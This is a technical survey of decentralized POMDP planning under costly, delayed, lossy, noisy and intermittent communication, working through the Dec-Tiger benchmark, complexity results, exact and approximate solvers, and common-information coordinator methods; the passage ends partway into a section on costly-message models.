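# Communication models for multiagent POMDPs: costly, delayed, lossy, noisy and intermittent channels in joint planning

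## Planning for a team with no channel and with a perfect one

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team acting under uncertainty. Several agents work towards one goal in an environment that changes partly at random. Each agent chooses its own action at every step and has its own sensors, which may be noisy or cover only part of the environment. The model builds on two older ones for a single agent. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the exact state of its environment, while in a partially observable one (POMDP) it gets only clues and has to work out how likely each state is. Teams of robots are the obvious application, but engineers have also used the model for sharing a transmission line and controlling traffic lights.

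Agents in the basic Dec-POMDP cannot send each other messages. Real agents often can, but radio drains the battery, packets arrive late or not at all, noise garbles signals, and hills sometimes block the link. Researchers have extended the model to cover each of these channels. With any of them, the best result a team can achieve lies between two limiting cases, one with no messages and one in which every agent immediately learns what the others have observed, without error or any penalty for communicating. These cases differ greatly in the reward the team can obtain and in how hard it is to compute the best plan.

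### A team that cannot talk

Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, define a Dec-POMDP by the following parts (the letters vary from paper to paper):

- D, a set of n agents, and S, a finite set of states of the environment;
- A, the set of joint actions, where a joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ takes one action from each agent's own finite list Aᵢ;
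- O, the set of joint observations o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩, built in the same way from the lists Oᵢ;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a moves the environment from state s to state s′;
- P(o | a, s′), the probability of joint observation o when a has led to s′;
- R(s, a), a single reward for the whole team;
- b₀, the probabilities of the possible starting states.

The horizon h is the number of decision steps. At each step every agent acts, the team collects its reward, the state changes, and agent i receives only its own component oᵢ of the joint observation.

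An agent's local history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. A local policy πᵢ assigns an action to every local history that agent i might have, and a joint policy π = ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩ is one local policy per agent. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward,

V(π) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to h − 1 and s₀ drawn from b₀.

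A planner computes all the local policies together before the agents start acting, so each agent knows what every other agent would do after any given history. But at run time, an agent does not know which histories the others have had.

The number of candidate plans grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because a local policy needs an entry for every possible history and the number of histories is itself exponential in the horizon. An agent with three actions and two possible observations has 27 local policies at horizon 2, 2,187 at horizon 3 and over 14 million at horizon 4. Two such agents have about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies at horizon 4.

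### The tiger problem

A two-agent problem of exactly this size has become the field's standard test. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapted it in 2003 from a well-known single-agent puzzle, and later authors call it Dec-Tiger. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. Behind one is a tiger, behind the other a treasure, and at the start either arrangement is equally likely. Each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. The team's reward depends on both choices:

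| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the right door | +20 | −50 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | +20 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One opens the right door, the other listens | +9 | −101 |
| One opens the left door, the other listens | −101 | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |

When both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. When either agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger on a random side, and what the agents hear at that step carries no information.

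Suppose that both agents have listened once and that one decision remains, so that only its reward counts. The rewards and probabilities used here come from Nair and colleagues, but the calculation is not in their paper. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being behind the left-hand door. If it could rely on its partner to draw the same conclusion, opening the right-hand door together would have an expected reward of 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. But the probability that the partner heard the tiger on the same side is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. With the remaining probability of 0.255, the partner acts on what it heard and opens the other door, and the team loses 100.

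If both agents follow their own ears, then, the decision is worth

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.175.

If one agent opens a door based on what it heard while the other listens, the expected reward is 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. If one agent opens the right-hand door only after hearing the tiger on the left, and both listen otherwise, the expected reward is −4.75. If both listen again, the reward is −2. Each agent has nine local rules here (three actions for each of two observations), which makes 81 pairs, and none has an expected reward above −2.

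Listening longer can replace some of the missing messages. If the agents listen a second time, and each then opens a door only if it heard the tiger on the same side twice, the final decision is worth about +9.19. Each agent's history is then reliable enough to serve as evidence about the other's.

That last point holds for every Dec-POMDP. A lone agent in a POMDP can summarize its past as a probability for each state, and it needs nothing more to act well. Nair and colleagues show why a team member needs more. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces an ordinary POMDP, but the hidden "state" of that POMDP consists of the real state and everything the others have observed. After one round of listening, an agent that heard left must track four cases: tiger left and partner heard left (0.7225), tiger left and partner heard right (0.1275), tiger right and partner heard left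 (0.0225), and tiger right and partner heard right (0.1275). The number of cases doubles with each further observation the partner makes. Their algorithm, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies, uses these probabilities to improve one agent's policy while holding the others fixed. It then moves to the next agent, and stops when no change to a single agent's policy helps. The resulting plan can be only locally best, since improving it further may require two agents to change their policies at the same time.

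### Why silence makes planning so hard

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) established how hard the general case is. The problem is to decide whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with expected reward of at least K, for horizons shorter than the number of states. With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it were allowed to guess the answer and only had to check it. The corresponding POMDP problem, with a single agent, is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially, but may take a very long time.

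Membership in NEXP is easy to show, because a nondeterministic machine can guess a joint policy, write it out in exponential time, and compute its expected reward. Hardness is more difficult to prove, and Bernstein and colleagues do it by reduction from a tiling problem. The problem is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled with given tile types under rules for which types may sit side by side or one above the other. It is NEXP-complete if the input gives n in binary, since a few digits then describe an enormous grid.

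The reduction turns the puzzle into a game for two agents that cannot communicate. The environment draws two grid positions at random, bit by bit, showing the first to one agent and the second to the other. Each agent then names a tile. The team receives 0 if equal positions get equal tiles, the top left corner gets its prescribed tile, and horizontal and vertical neighbours get compatible tiles. It receives −1 if any of these conditions fails. The agents can achieve an expected reward of 0 only if their policies encode the same complete, legal tiling. The environment stays small because its state records how the two positions relate rather than the positions themselves.

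This construction would not work if the agents could communicate. Two agents that could compare positions would only need to pick two tiles that fit those two squares, which doesn't require a tiling of the whole grid. The problem is hard because each agent must commit in advance to answers that fit every square its partner might be asked about.

P and NEXP have been proved to be different classes, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general problem. Bernstein and colleagues also expect exact algorithms to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which is likely but has not been proved.

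### Sharing everything, at once and for free

With a perfect channel, each agent broadcasts its latest observation after every step, all the messages arrive intact before anyone has to act, and sending them does not reduce the team's reward. This model is the multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, define the MPOMDP and the no-channel model on the same tuple. The states, actions, observations and rewards are identical, and only the histories on which a policy may depend differ. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis, in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, picture a puppeteer who receives every observation and chooses every action. They add that instantaneous communication does not exist, but the assumption is tolerable when messages travel quickly compared with the time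 available before each decision.

All the agents now have the same evidence, and one probability distribution over states sums it up. This is the joint belief b. After joint action a and joint observation o, Bayes' rule turns it into

b′(s′) = P(o | a, s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

where the denominator, the overall probability of observing o, makes the new values add up to one. Two different pasts that lead to the same joint belief call for the same plan, so the planner can throw the histories away. Writing R(b, a) for the expected immediate reward Σₛ R(s, a) b(s), the best value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards satisfies a Bellman equation:

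Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) · maxₐ′ Q(b′, a′).

Each possible joint observation leads to a new joint belief. The team picks the best joint action for that belief, and the equation averages the resulting values over the observations. At the last step, only R(b, a) remains.

Algorithms for POMDPs depend heavily on this function being piecewise-linear and convex. For each joint action, there is a finite set of vectors such that Q(b, a) is the largest inner product b · v among them. At the last step, this holds because R(b, a) is a weighted sum of the entries of b. At earlier steps, each way of assigning a later vector to every joint observation gives a value that is linear in b, because the factor P(o | b, a) in the Bellman equation cancels the same factor in the denominator of the belief update. For each joint action there are finitely many such assignments, and Q(b, a) is the maximum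 over them. A solver can therefore store a function over infinitely many beliefs as a finite list of vectors, and drop any vector that does not give the maximum at any belief.

In the tiger problem with one decision left, let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door together is worth 70p − 50, opening the left door together is worth 20 − 70p, and listening is worth −2. No other joint action is best for any p. The value function is therefore the maximum of three straight lines, flat at −2 between p = 0.314 and p = 0.686 and rising to 20 at either end. A single agent that has heard the tiger once on the left has p = 0.85, well above the 0.686 threshold for opening the right door. Uncertainty about the partner therefore keeps the silent team from opening a door far more than uncertainty about the tiger does.

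Sharing removes that doubt. The two observations agree with probability 0.745, and when they do the joint belief in the side they indicate is 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. The team opens the other door together. When the observations conflict they cancel out, the joint belief returns to one half, and the team listens. Counted before the agents know what they have heard, the decision is worth

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.815.

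Silence was worth −2, so perfect sharing adds 14.815 to this one decision, again by direct calculation from the benchmark's numbers.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011) prove that no other use of a free channel can do better than full sharing. Their paper, *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, dates from 2002 and adds explicit messages and their costs to the team model. Suppose the team earns K under some other scheme, which may involve silence, selective reporting or even lying, together with rules for acting on the messages. Under full sharing every agent knows every observation, so each can work out, step by step, which messages the other scheme would have sent, what each teammate would have believed after receiving them, and what each would then have done. If the agents take those same actions, they also earn K. The best policy under full sharing is therefore at least as good as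 the best policy under any other scheme.

The argument assumes that messages can carry a whole observation, that agents forget nothing, and that communication involves no penalty, delay or error. It shows only that sharing observations is never worse, and in some problems sharing gains nothing. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, messages can reduce the team's reward but never directly increase it, so the result is also an upper bound for every other channel, and none can add more than 14.815 to the value of the tiger decision above.

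They then use the result to place the free-sharing problem in PSPACE. Since the agents may as well broadcast everything, treat each joint action as one action and each joint observation as one observation, and the team becomes a single agent in an ordinary POMDP. Conversely, every POMDP is a team of one. Planning under free sharing is therefore PSPACE-complete. The same reasoning, combined with the hardness results of Bernstein and colleagues, gives a fuller picture of what the perfect channel does to complexity:

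| What the observations reveal | No channel | Free, instant, exact sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Even pooled, they may leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete (two or more agents) | PSPACE-complete |
| Pooled, they identify the state | NEXP-complete (three or more agents) | P-complete |
| Each agent alone can identify the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| They reveal nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

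The steepest drop in complexity is in the second row, because P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. There the team as a whole has complete information, and the problem is hard only because that information is scattered among the agents. In the last two rows the channel changes nothing, because the agents have nothing to tell each other. Large teams remain difficult even for the central controller in the right-hand column, because the number of joint actions is exponential in the number of agents.

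### How solvers work now

Exact solvers for teams with no channel use bounds that assume one exists. The leading family, multi-agent A* (MAA*), searches a tree whose nodes are partial joint policies. The root fixes no actions, each branch fixes some more, and the leaves are complete plans. For each node the solver computes an upper bound on the value of any completion. It always expands the node with the highest bound, so the first complete plan it selects is optimal. Assuming that the agents will communicate gives such a bound. The MPOMDP value is one, and the value when observations reach the other agents one step late is a tighter one. In 2023, Koops, Jansen and colleagues presented RS-MAA*, the strongest exact version so far, in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\*, for Dec-POMDPs*. It fixes one action for one history of one agent at a time, so a node in the tiger problem has three children,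 where the older method could create 81 or more. Its bound assumes that the agents pool their observations once, early on, and never again. This leaves a smaller Dec-POMDP from each resulting belief, which the solver bounds in the same way, stopping after 200 nodes and using the bound reached by then. RS-MAA* also merges histories for which the same action is provably best. On Dec-Tiger it raised the longest horizon with a known optimal plan from 6 to 12, and solving horizon 12 took 762 seconds. In March 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues still called RS-MAA* the state of the art, and they built on it an exact solver, RS-SDA*, for teams whose ability to share information depends on the state and on their actions.

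Another exact approach recovers the convenient shape of the POMDP value function for teams that cannot communicate. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proves that the optimal value is piecewise-linear and convex over occupancy states, which are joint distributions over the state and all the agents' histories. However, an occupancy state has to cover more histories with every step, while a joint belief always has one entry per state.

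Solvers for longer horizons have to give up the guarantee of an optimal policy. The approximate solver by Koops and colleagues (2024) lets each agent remember only its last few observations and discards unpromising branches of the search. A companion program computes upper bounds by periodically revealing the state to the agents. On Box Pushing, in which two robots earn most by moving a large box together, the policy for horizon 100 earns 2,433.5 against an upper bound of 2,453.4, so it is within 1% of the optimum. The gap is larger on Dec-Tiger, where the policy for horizon 50 earns 81.0 against a bound of 101.3. Some of that gap is surely due to a loose bound, since periodically learning where the tiger is helps the agents greatly. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) aims only for a locally optimal policy, found in polynomial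 time.

Exact solutions with and without communication show the value of a perfect channel over a whole task. For Dec-Tiger, Al-Husseini and colleagues report values of 12.22 without communication and 47.72 with full sharing at horizon 8, and 15.18 and 60.51 at horizon 10. (Their appendix gives the hearing accuracy as 0.75, but the values are those of the standard problem, where it is 0.85.) Without communication, the value falls slightly from 15.57 at horizon 9 to 15.18 at horizon 10, because the agents must act at the extra step and even listening has a reward of −2.

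Few problems gain as much from communication as the tiger problem. In the Box Pushing runs at horizon 5, the team earns 107.73 without communication and 109.09 when fully informed. In Fire Fighting, where two agents choose which of three houses to hose down, the corresponding values at the same horizon are −7.07 and −6.98. The tiger problem combines noisy private observations with a severe penalty for acting on different conclusions, which makes it sensitive to differences between channels but a poor guide to how much a typical team would gain from one.

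## What a channel lets the agents know in common, and how to plan from that

Most channels fall between silence and perfect sharing, and a planner needs a precise description of the one at hand. Six questions supply most of it:

- Who decides that a message goes out? A fixed protocol may send one at every step, or the agents may choose when to send.
- What may a message contain? It could be the sender's latest observation, everything the sender has seen since its last message, or one symbol from a short list.
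- When does it arrive? The receiver may get it before its next action, or several steps later.
- Can it disappear or change on the way?
- Does the sender find out what became of it? Some systems return an acknowledgement, a signal that tells the sender its message arrived.
- Does the link depend on the state of the environment, or on what the agents do?

On a costly channel, messages arrive at once and intact, but each one reduces the team's reward, so the agents must decide which are worth sending. On a delayed channel, messages arrive intact but late. On a lossy channel, each message either arrives intact or is lost, usually at random. Noise is harder on the receiver, who gets a message but cannot tell whether it matches what the partner sent. An intermittent link drops and returns for reasons included in the model, such as the distance between two robots, so the agents can predict a break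 and sometimes move to restore the link. A weak radio link may have all of these faults at once.

Costly communication can be modeled in different ways. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, extend the Dec-POMDP with an alphabet of messages, each with its own cost, and a null message that costs nothing. At every step the agents act, observe, and then send messages that arrive instantly, so each agent needs one policy for its actions and another for its messages. Under one-way communication, each agent that sends a message incurs its cost. In an exchange, all the agents reveal what they have observed when any one of them initiates it, and the team incurs a single cost. Acknowledgements may add to the cost.

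### Communicating through actions

The basic Dec-POMDP has no messages, but agents can still communicate through their actions. The probability of a joint observation, P(o | a, s′), depends on the joint action, so one agent's action can change what another observes. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication. In their example, two robots have agreed to meet at one place if the first sees the second at location A, and at another place otherwise. The second robot can then choose the meeting place by where it stands. Solving a Dec-POMDP therefore includes deciding what to communicate this way, and when.

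They treat shared features of the environment that no agent controls as a separate case. For example, two robots that can both see the weather might agree to meet in one place if the sun shines and in another if it doesn't. They can then meet without sending each other any messages.

Control theorists call the use of actions as messages *signalling*. Mahajan (2018), in *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing*, studies systems in which every controller sees the others' actions one step later. Each action changes the state, affects what the controller can later infer, and gives the other controllers evidence about what it has observed. In one of his examples, two users share a radio channel, and each can store one packet. If only one transmits, its packet gets through. If both transmit, the packets collide and both users keep theirs. Suppose the plan tells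 user 2 to transmit whenever it has a packet, and user 1 sees no transmission. User 1 can then conclude that user 2 had no packet. If the plan had told user 2 to wait, user 1 would have learned nothing from the lack of a transmission. An agent therefore needs to know its partner's policy to interpret its partner's actions.

When actions are real numbers, a controller can in theory encode its entire observation in an arbitrarily small change to its action, and some earlier work relied on this method. Mahajan points out that the method fails when there are finitely many actions, as in most communication networks, and that sending a real number without error would require a channel of infinite capacity.

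Agents in the tiger problem have almost no opportunity to signal to each other. An agent that listens twice hears the tiger on the same side both times with probability 0.745 if its partner was listening too, and 0.5 if the partner opened a door in between. Hearing it on different sides is therefore only weak evidence that the partner opened a door, and opening a door to send that signal could lose the team 101 points.

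### Turning a channel into an ordinary Dec-POMDP

A modeller can turn explicit messages into ordinary actions and observations. Goldman and Zilberstein do this for exchanges of observations by adding one bit to the state. When the bit is 0, the agents act on the environment as usual. When it is 1, each agent announces its latest observation as its action and receives the other's announcement as its new observation. The environment does not change during this step, and the bit then returns to 0. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) uses the same idea to expand a problem with horizon h to 2h steps. On odd steps the agents choose what to share and incur the communication cost, and on even steps they act and collect their reward.

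Other channels need different additions to the model. With a delay of d steps, the state must include the messages still in transit, which are the last d joint observations. With a lossy channel, the receiver observes a blank instead of the message with some probability. With a noisy channel, the observation function gives the probability of receiving each symbol given the symbol sent. An intermittent link needs a state variable for whether the link is up, with transition probabilities that may depend on the agents' actions.

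After this conversion, any Dec-POMDP solver can take the problem as input. Goldman and Zilberstein find that communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problem they analyse. The penalty for sending a message may be so high that the team never sends any, which leaves the problem as hard as it was without a channel.

The conversion can make a small problem look much larger than it is. Suppose both agents in the tiger problem have listened once and must make a single decision, but each can first announce "left", announce "right" or stay silent. An agent's message rule picks one of these three options for each of the two sounds it could have heard. Its action rule picks one of three actions for each of the six combinations of what it heard and what it received. That makes 3² × 3⁶ = 6,561 rules per agent and about 43 million pairs, compared with 81 pairs without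 communication. But if the exchange is free, both agents will end up with the same two observations. A planner that uses this fact needs to compare only nine joint actions for each of four joint observations, or 36 cases in all.

A generic solver does not use the shortcut because it treats a received message as one more entry in a private history. The observation probabilities imply that the agents hold the same information after an exchange, but the solver does not check for this and keeps a separate entry in each policy for every history that could have led to that shared information.

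### Planning from what everyone knows

In control theory, an information structure describes who knows what, and when. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, fails when the agents know different things. An agent's expected future reward then depends on the other agents' past and future policies as well as its own belief about the state. The agents' beliefs may also differ, because each has its own evidence.

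Planning from the information that the agents share avoids this problem. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces the idea with a one-step problem. Two agents both see a signal Y*, and each also sees a signal of its own. All signals and actions are binary. Each agent faces four combinations of signals, so it has 16 possible rules, and a brute-force search has to evaluate 256 pairs of rules. Because both agents know Y*, a planner can solve the problem separately for each of its two values. For each value, an agent needs only a rule from its own signal to an action. Each agent has four such rules, which gives 16 pairs per value and 32 evaluations in total.

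For longer problems the method has seven steps. (The paper minimizes costs. The version here maximizes rewards.)

1. Split what each agent knows into two parts. The common information c is everything that every agent knows and knows that the others know. The private information pᵢ is whatever else agent i knows.

2. Imagine a coordinator who sees c and nothing more. It cannot choose the agents' actions directly, because good actions depend on private information.

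3. Let the coordinator choose prescriptions. A prescription γᵢ is a rule that gives an action γᵢ(pᵢ) for every value that agent i's private information might take. The agent looks up its own value and acts.

4. Treat the coordinator's task as a POMDP. Its hidden state is the state of the environment together with all the private information, (s, p₁, …, pₙ). Its action is the joint prescription γ = ⟨γ₁, …, γₙ⟩, and its observation z is whatever has just become common. Given the current hidden state and γ, earlier events have no further influence on what happens next, as a POMDP requires.

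5. Define the coordinator's belief over this hidden state, β(s, p₁, …, pₙ) = P(s, p₁, …, pₙ | c, all earlier prescriptions). When z arrives, the coordinator rules out every combination that could not have produced z under the prescriptions it gave. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and moves them forward one step.

6. Solve backwards from the last step with

 V(β) = max over γ of [ R(β, γ) + Σ_z P(z | β, γ) · V(β′) ],

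 where β′ is the updated belief and R(β, γ) is the expected immediate reward, Σ β(s, p₁, …, pₙ) · R(s, γ₁(p₁), …, γₙ(pₙ)). At the last step, only R(β, γ) remains.

7. Translate the result back. The coordinator uses nothing but common information, so each agent can carry out its calculations for itself. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) describes this as every agent running its own copy of the coordinator. All the copies receive the same input and produce the same prescriptions, so the team never needs a real coordinator.

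The translation loses no reward. Any joint policy can be turned into a coordinator strategy that prescribes, for each value of c, how each agent would react to its private information under that policy. Conversely, agents who compute the coordinator's prescriptions themselves take the same actions as they would under its orders. If chance events are also the same, the two systems pass through the same states and earn the same rewards.

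The equation in step 6 has the form of the Bellman equation for perfect sharing, with prescriptions in place of joint actions. R(β, γ) is linear in β, and Nayyar and colleagues note that the value function is piecewise linear, as in any POMDP (convex for rewards, concave for costs). POMDP algorithms therefore apply. If the agents have no private information, a prescription is just an action, β is the joint belief, and the equation reduces to the MPOMDP equation.

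The tiger problem shows how the method works when only some of the information is common. Suppose agent 2 receives agent 1's observation before they act, but agent 1 receives nothing from agent 2. Agent 1's observation is then common information, and only agent 2 has private information. If agent 1 heard the tiger on the left, the coordinator's belief covers the same four cases, with the same probabilities, as the belief of an agent that heard left and has no channel.

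The coordinator chooses one of three actions for agent 1 and one of nine rules for agent 2, so there are 27 joint prescriptions for each of the two sounds agent 1 might have heard, or 54 in total. A search over complete policies would have to cover 729 pairs. The best prescription is for both agents to open the right-hand door, whatever agent 2 heard. It gives an expected reward of 9.5, which the agents could not achieve when agent 1 could not rely on agent 2 to open the same door.

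Agent 2 should ignore its own observation even if it heard the tiger on the right. In that case, the two agents' observations cancel out and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. But agent 1 does not know this and will open the right-hand door anyway. Opening the door together is worth −15 on average, while listening as agent 1 opens it is worth −46. By this calculation, which none of the papers makes, a single message in one direction raises the value of the decision from −2 to 9.5. A full exchange would raise it to 12.815.

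### When the method applies

Nayyar and colleagues call their conditions partial history sharing. Each agent has its current observation, a local memory holding some of its own past observations and actions, and access to a shared memory that all the agents can read. After acting, it copies part of its local information to the shared memory. The method needs the following:

- A protocol fixed in advance determines what each agent copies and what it keeps.
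- The shared memory never loses anything, and every agent has access to all of it.
- What an agent stores locally comes only from its own local information, never from the shared memory.
- The random disturbances in the environment and in the sensors are independent of each other and from one step to the next.

If the shared memory could shrink, the coordinator would lose evidence and could no longer compute its next belief from its current one. If agents could store shared data locally, the coordinator's hidden state would have to include the shared memory, which grows at every step.

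The agents can follow different protocols. For example, one agent's data may take two steps to reach the shared memory and another's five. The model also allows observations that all the agents make directly, such as the weather. An earlier version included direct but noisy links between agents, and Nayyar and colleagues show that each version can represent the other. A symbol received over such a link counts as part of the receiver's private observations. The method extends to infinite horizons with discounted rewards if the set of possible values of the private information does not grow over time.

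Optional messages satisfy the requirement of a fixed protocol if the model treats the decision to communicate as a separate action. For instance, the coordinator in *Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (2021) has one belief before the agents decide whether to communicate and another afterwards.

If agent 1 sends its observation over a link that can lose messages and agent 2 receives it, both agents know the observation, but it is not yet common information because agent 1 cannot tell whether the message arrived. If the coordinator based its prescriptions on the message having arrived, agent 1 could not work out its own prescription. Acknowledgements therefore affect what the agents can plan together, even though they carry no information about the environment.

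### The price of private information

The expensive part of the method is the maximization over prescriptions. An agent with |Aᵢ| actions whose private information can take |Pᵢ| values has |Aᵢ| to the power |Pᵢ| prescriptions. The number of joint prescriptions is the product of these numbers over the agents, as *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) sets out. That paper builds search trees as the agents act, to avoid going through them all. In the tiger problem, the number of joint prescriptions depends on how many sounds each agent has heard and not shared:

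| Unshared sounds per agent | Values of private information | Joint prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,046,721 |
| 4 | 16 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

These are the choices at a single belief and a single step. Finding the best joint prescription is NP-hard in general, even when only one decision remains, so there is probably no polynomial-time method.

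If no information becomes common to the agents, the method gains very little. The coordinator receives no observations, its belief depends only on the prescriptions it has already given, and each agent's private information is its whole local history. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) states that the method then coincides with the older designer's approach, in which a planner chooses every agent's complete decision rules in advance, one step at a time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the coordinator's belief becomes a distribution over the state and the joint history. This is the occupancy state used by exact solvers for teams without communication. The same paper concludes that such methods are usable when private information is small, which in practice means that the problem has been designed to make most observations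 public.

Sometimes a planner can first trim the private information. In the shared radio channel, each user's private information is the history of its own buffer, and the number of possible histories doubles with every step. Mahajan shows that, for any fixed policy of the other user, a user can respond optimally using only the current state from its buffer history, which has two possible values. He then applies the common-information method to the reduced problem and uses the structure of the system to simplify the coordinator's belief. Neither technique alone would have given a workable dynamic program, because private histories would keep growing under the common-information method, and fixing one user's policy at a time isn't a way to find how the two should coordinate.

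The common information can also take too many values to enumerate. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, show that if the agents forget nothing, the number of possible values of the common information times the number for the joint private information is at least (|O| · |A|)^(t−1) at step t, where |O| and |A| are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. Sharing moves histories from the private factor to the common one, but the product still grows exponentially with t. A planner that enumerates every possible shared history will therefore run out of time, however small the private part is.

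### Forgetting old messages and learning new ones

Liu and Zhang discard the older part of the common information, which causes little error if recent observations reveal enough about the state. Their condition, γ-observability, requires that for any two beliefs, the L1 distance between the resulting distributions of joint observations is at least γ times the L1 distance between the beliefs. In the tiger problem, γ is 0.7 when both agents listen and 0 after a door opens, because what they hear then carries no information.

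They also assume that the coordinator's belief for given common information does not depend on the policies the agents have followed. This holds when observations arrive one step late, because the agents then know every past observation and action and can apply Bayes' rule without knowing the policies behind the actions. It generally fails when agents see only each other's actions, as on the radio channel. When the assumption holds, a planner can work backwards over shared histories without considering every combination of past policies that might have produced them.

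Under these assumptions, and for several standard patterns of sharing, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Both sharing and informative observations are necessary, because with only one of them the task is PSPACE-hard, that is, at least as hard as planning for a general POMDP. For a team, though, an equilibrium may be only locally best, like the plans that Nair and colleagues' search produces. To find the team's best policy, Liu and Zhang need further assumptions about the structure of the problem.

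Liu and colleagues then let the agents choose what to share. Some baseline sharing is automatic, and the agents can share more at a communication cost. They focus on quasi-classical problems, in which an agent whose actions influence another's situation also has its information shared with that other agent. Finding even a nearly optimal policy can be PSPACE-hard outside this class. The problem is still NP-hard within the class if the decision to share may depend on private information, because an agent's choice to send something or stay silent then also conveys information.

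The paper avoids this by letting the decision to communicate depend only on common information. The agents can still share private observations, but what they have just observed cannot affect whether they share it. This rules out some sensible policies. For example, two agents whose shared evidence points to a tiger on the left could not agree that each will speak up only if it now hears the tiger on the right. With this restriction and a few others, including the assumption that the one-step choice of prescriptions is tractable, the paper gives quasi-polynomial algorithms for both planning with a known model and learning without one.

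They tested the learning algorithm on Dec-Tiger and on a small benchmark called Grid3x3, with 20 random seeds and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Observations arrived one step late for free, and sharing anything sooner had a price per item. At horizon 10, the average totals after subtracting communication costs were as follows:

| Problem | No extra sharing | Price 0.1 | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Full free sharing |
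|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

On Dec-Tiger, lower communication costs led to better results, as theory predicts. The last Grid3x3 figure cannot be the value of an optimal policy, because Pynadath and Tambe proved that full sharing at no cost is at least as good as any alternative, and here it did far worse than sharing at a cost. The total under full sharing also fell from 0.48 at horizon 4 to 0.15 at horizon 10, although no reward was negative. The learner must have found poor policies in that setting, perhaps because full sharing gave it many more shared histories to learn about. The paper concludes that communication raises the team's value and makes learning more efficient. Its Dec-Tiger results support the first claim better than its Grid3x3 results do.

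### What is common under each channel

The table lists the common and private information the agents have when they choose their actions for step t. In every row, the agents remember everything, and messages carry the sender's full observations and actions unless noted otherwise in that row.

| Channel | Common information | Private information of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | Nothing beyond the plan | Its whole local history |
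| Perfect sharing | All observations and all past actions | Nothing |
| Only past actions visible | All past actions | All its own observations |
| One way, from agent 1 to agent 2 | Agent 1's local history | Agent 1 has none; agent 2 has its own local history |
| Paid exchanges | Everything up to the last exchange, and the fact that none has happened since | What it has observed and done since then |
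| One step late | All observations and actions up to step t − 1 | Its latest observation |
| k steps late | All observations and actions up to step t − k | Its last k observations and last k − 1 actions |
| Exchange every k steps | Everything up to the last exchange | What it has observed and done since then |
| Lossy, with reliable acknowledgements | The messages that arrived, and which ones did | Its observations and actions that have not got through |
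| Lossy, without acknowledgements | No message, even if it arrived | Its local history and the messages it has received |
| Noisy, with no feedback to the sender | No message | Its local history and the symbols it has received |
| Intermittent, with a link status that all can see | Everything up to the last contact, and the record of when the link was up | What it has observed and done since then |

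## Messages that cost something: models, complexity and exact solution

When messages cost something, a team has to plan its messages and actions together, because what an agent should send depends on how its partner will react, and the partner's best reaction depends on what it can infer from receiving a message or not receiving one. Two groups published models of this problem in 2002 and 2003.

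### Two models with a price on messages

The earlier model is the communicative multiagent team decision problem, or COM-MTDP, from Pynadath and Tambe. It has the states, actions and observations of a Dec-POMDP, and adds three things:

- Σᵢ, the set of messages that agent i can send;
- Bᵢ, the set of belief states that agent i can be in, where a belief state is whatever the agent keeps in memory;
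- a communication term in the reward, so that R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ), where σ is the joint message and R_Σ is never positive.

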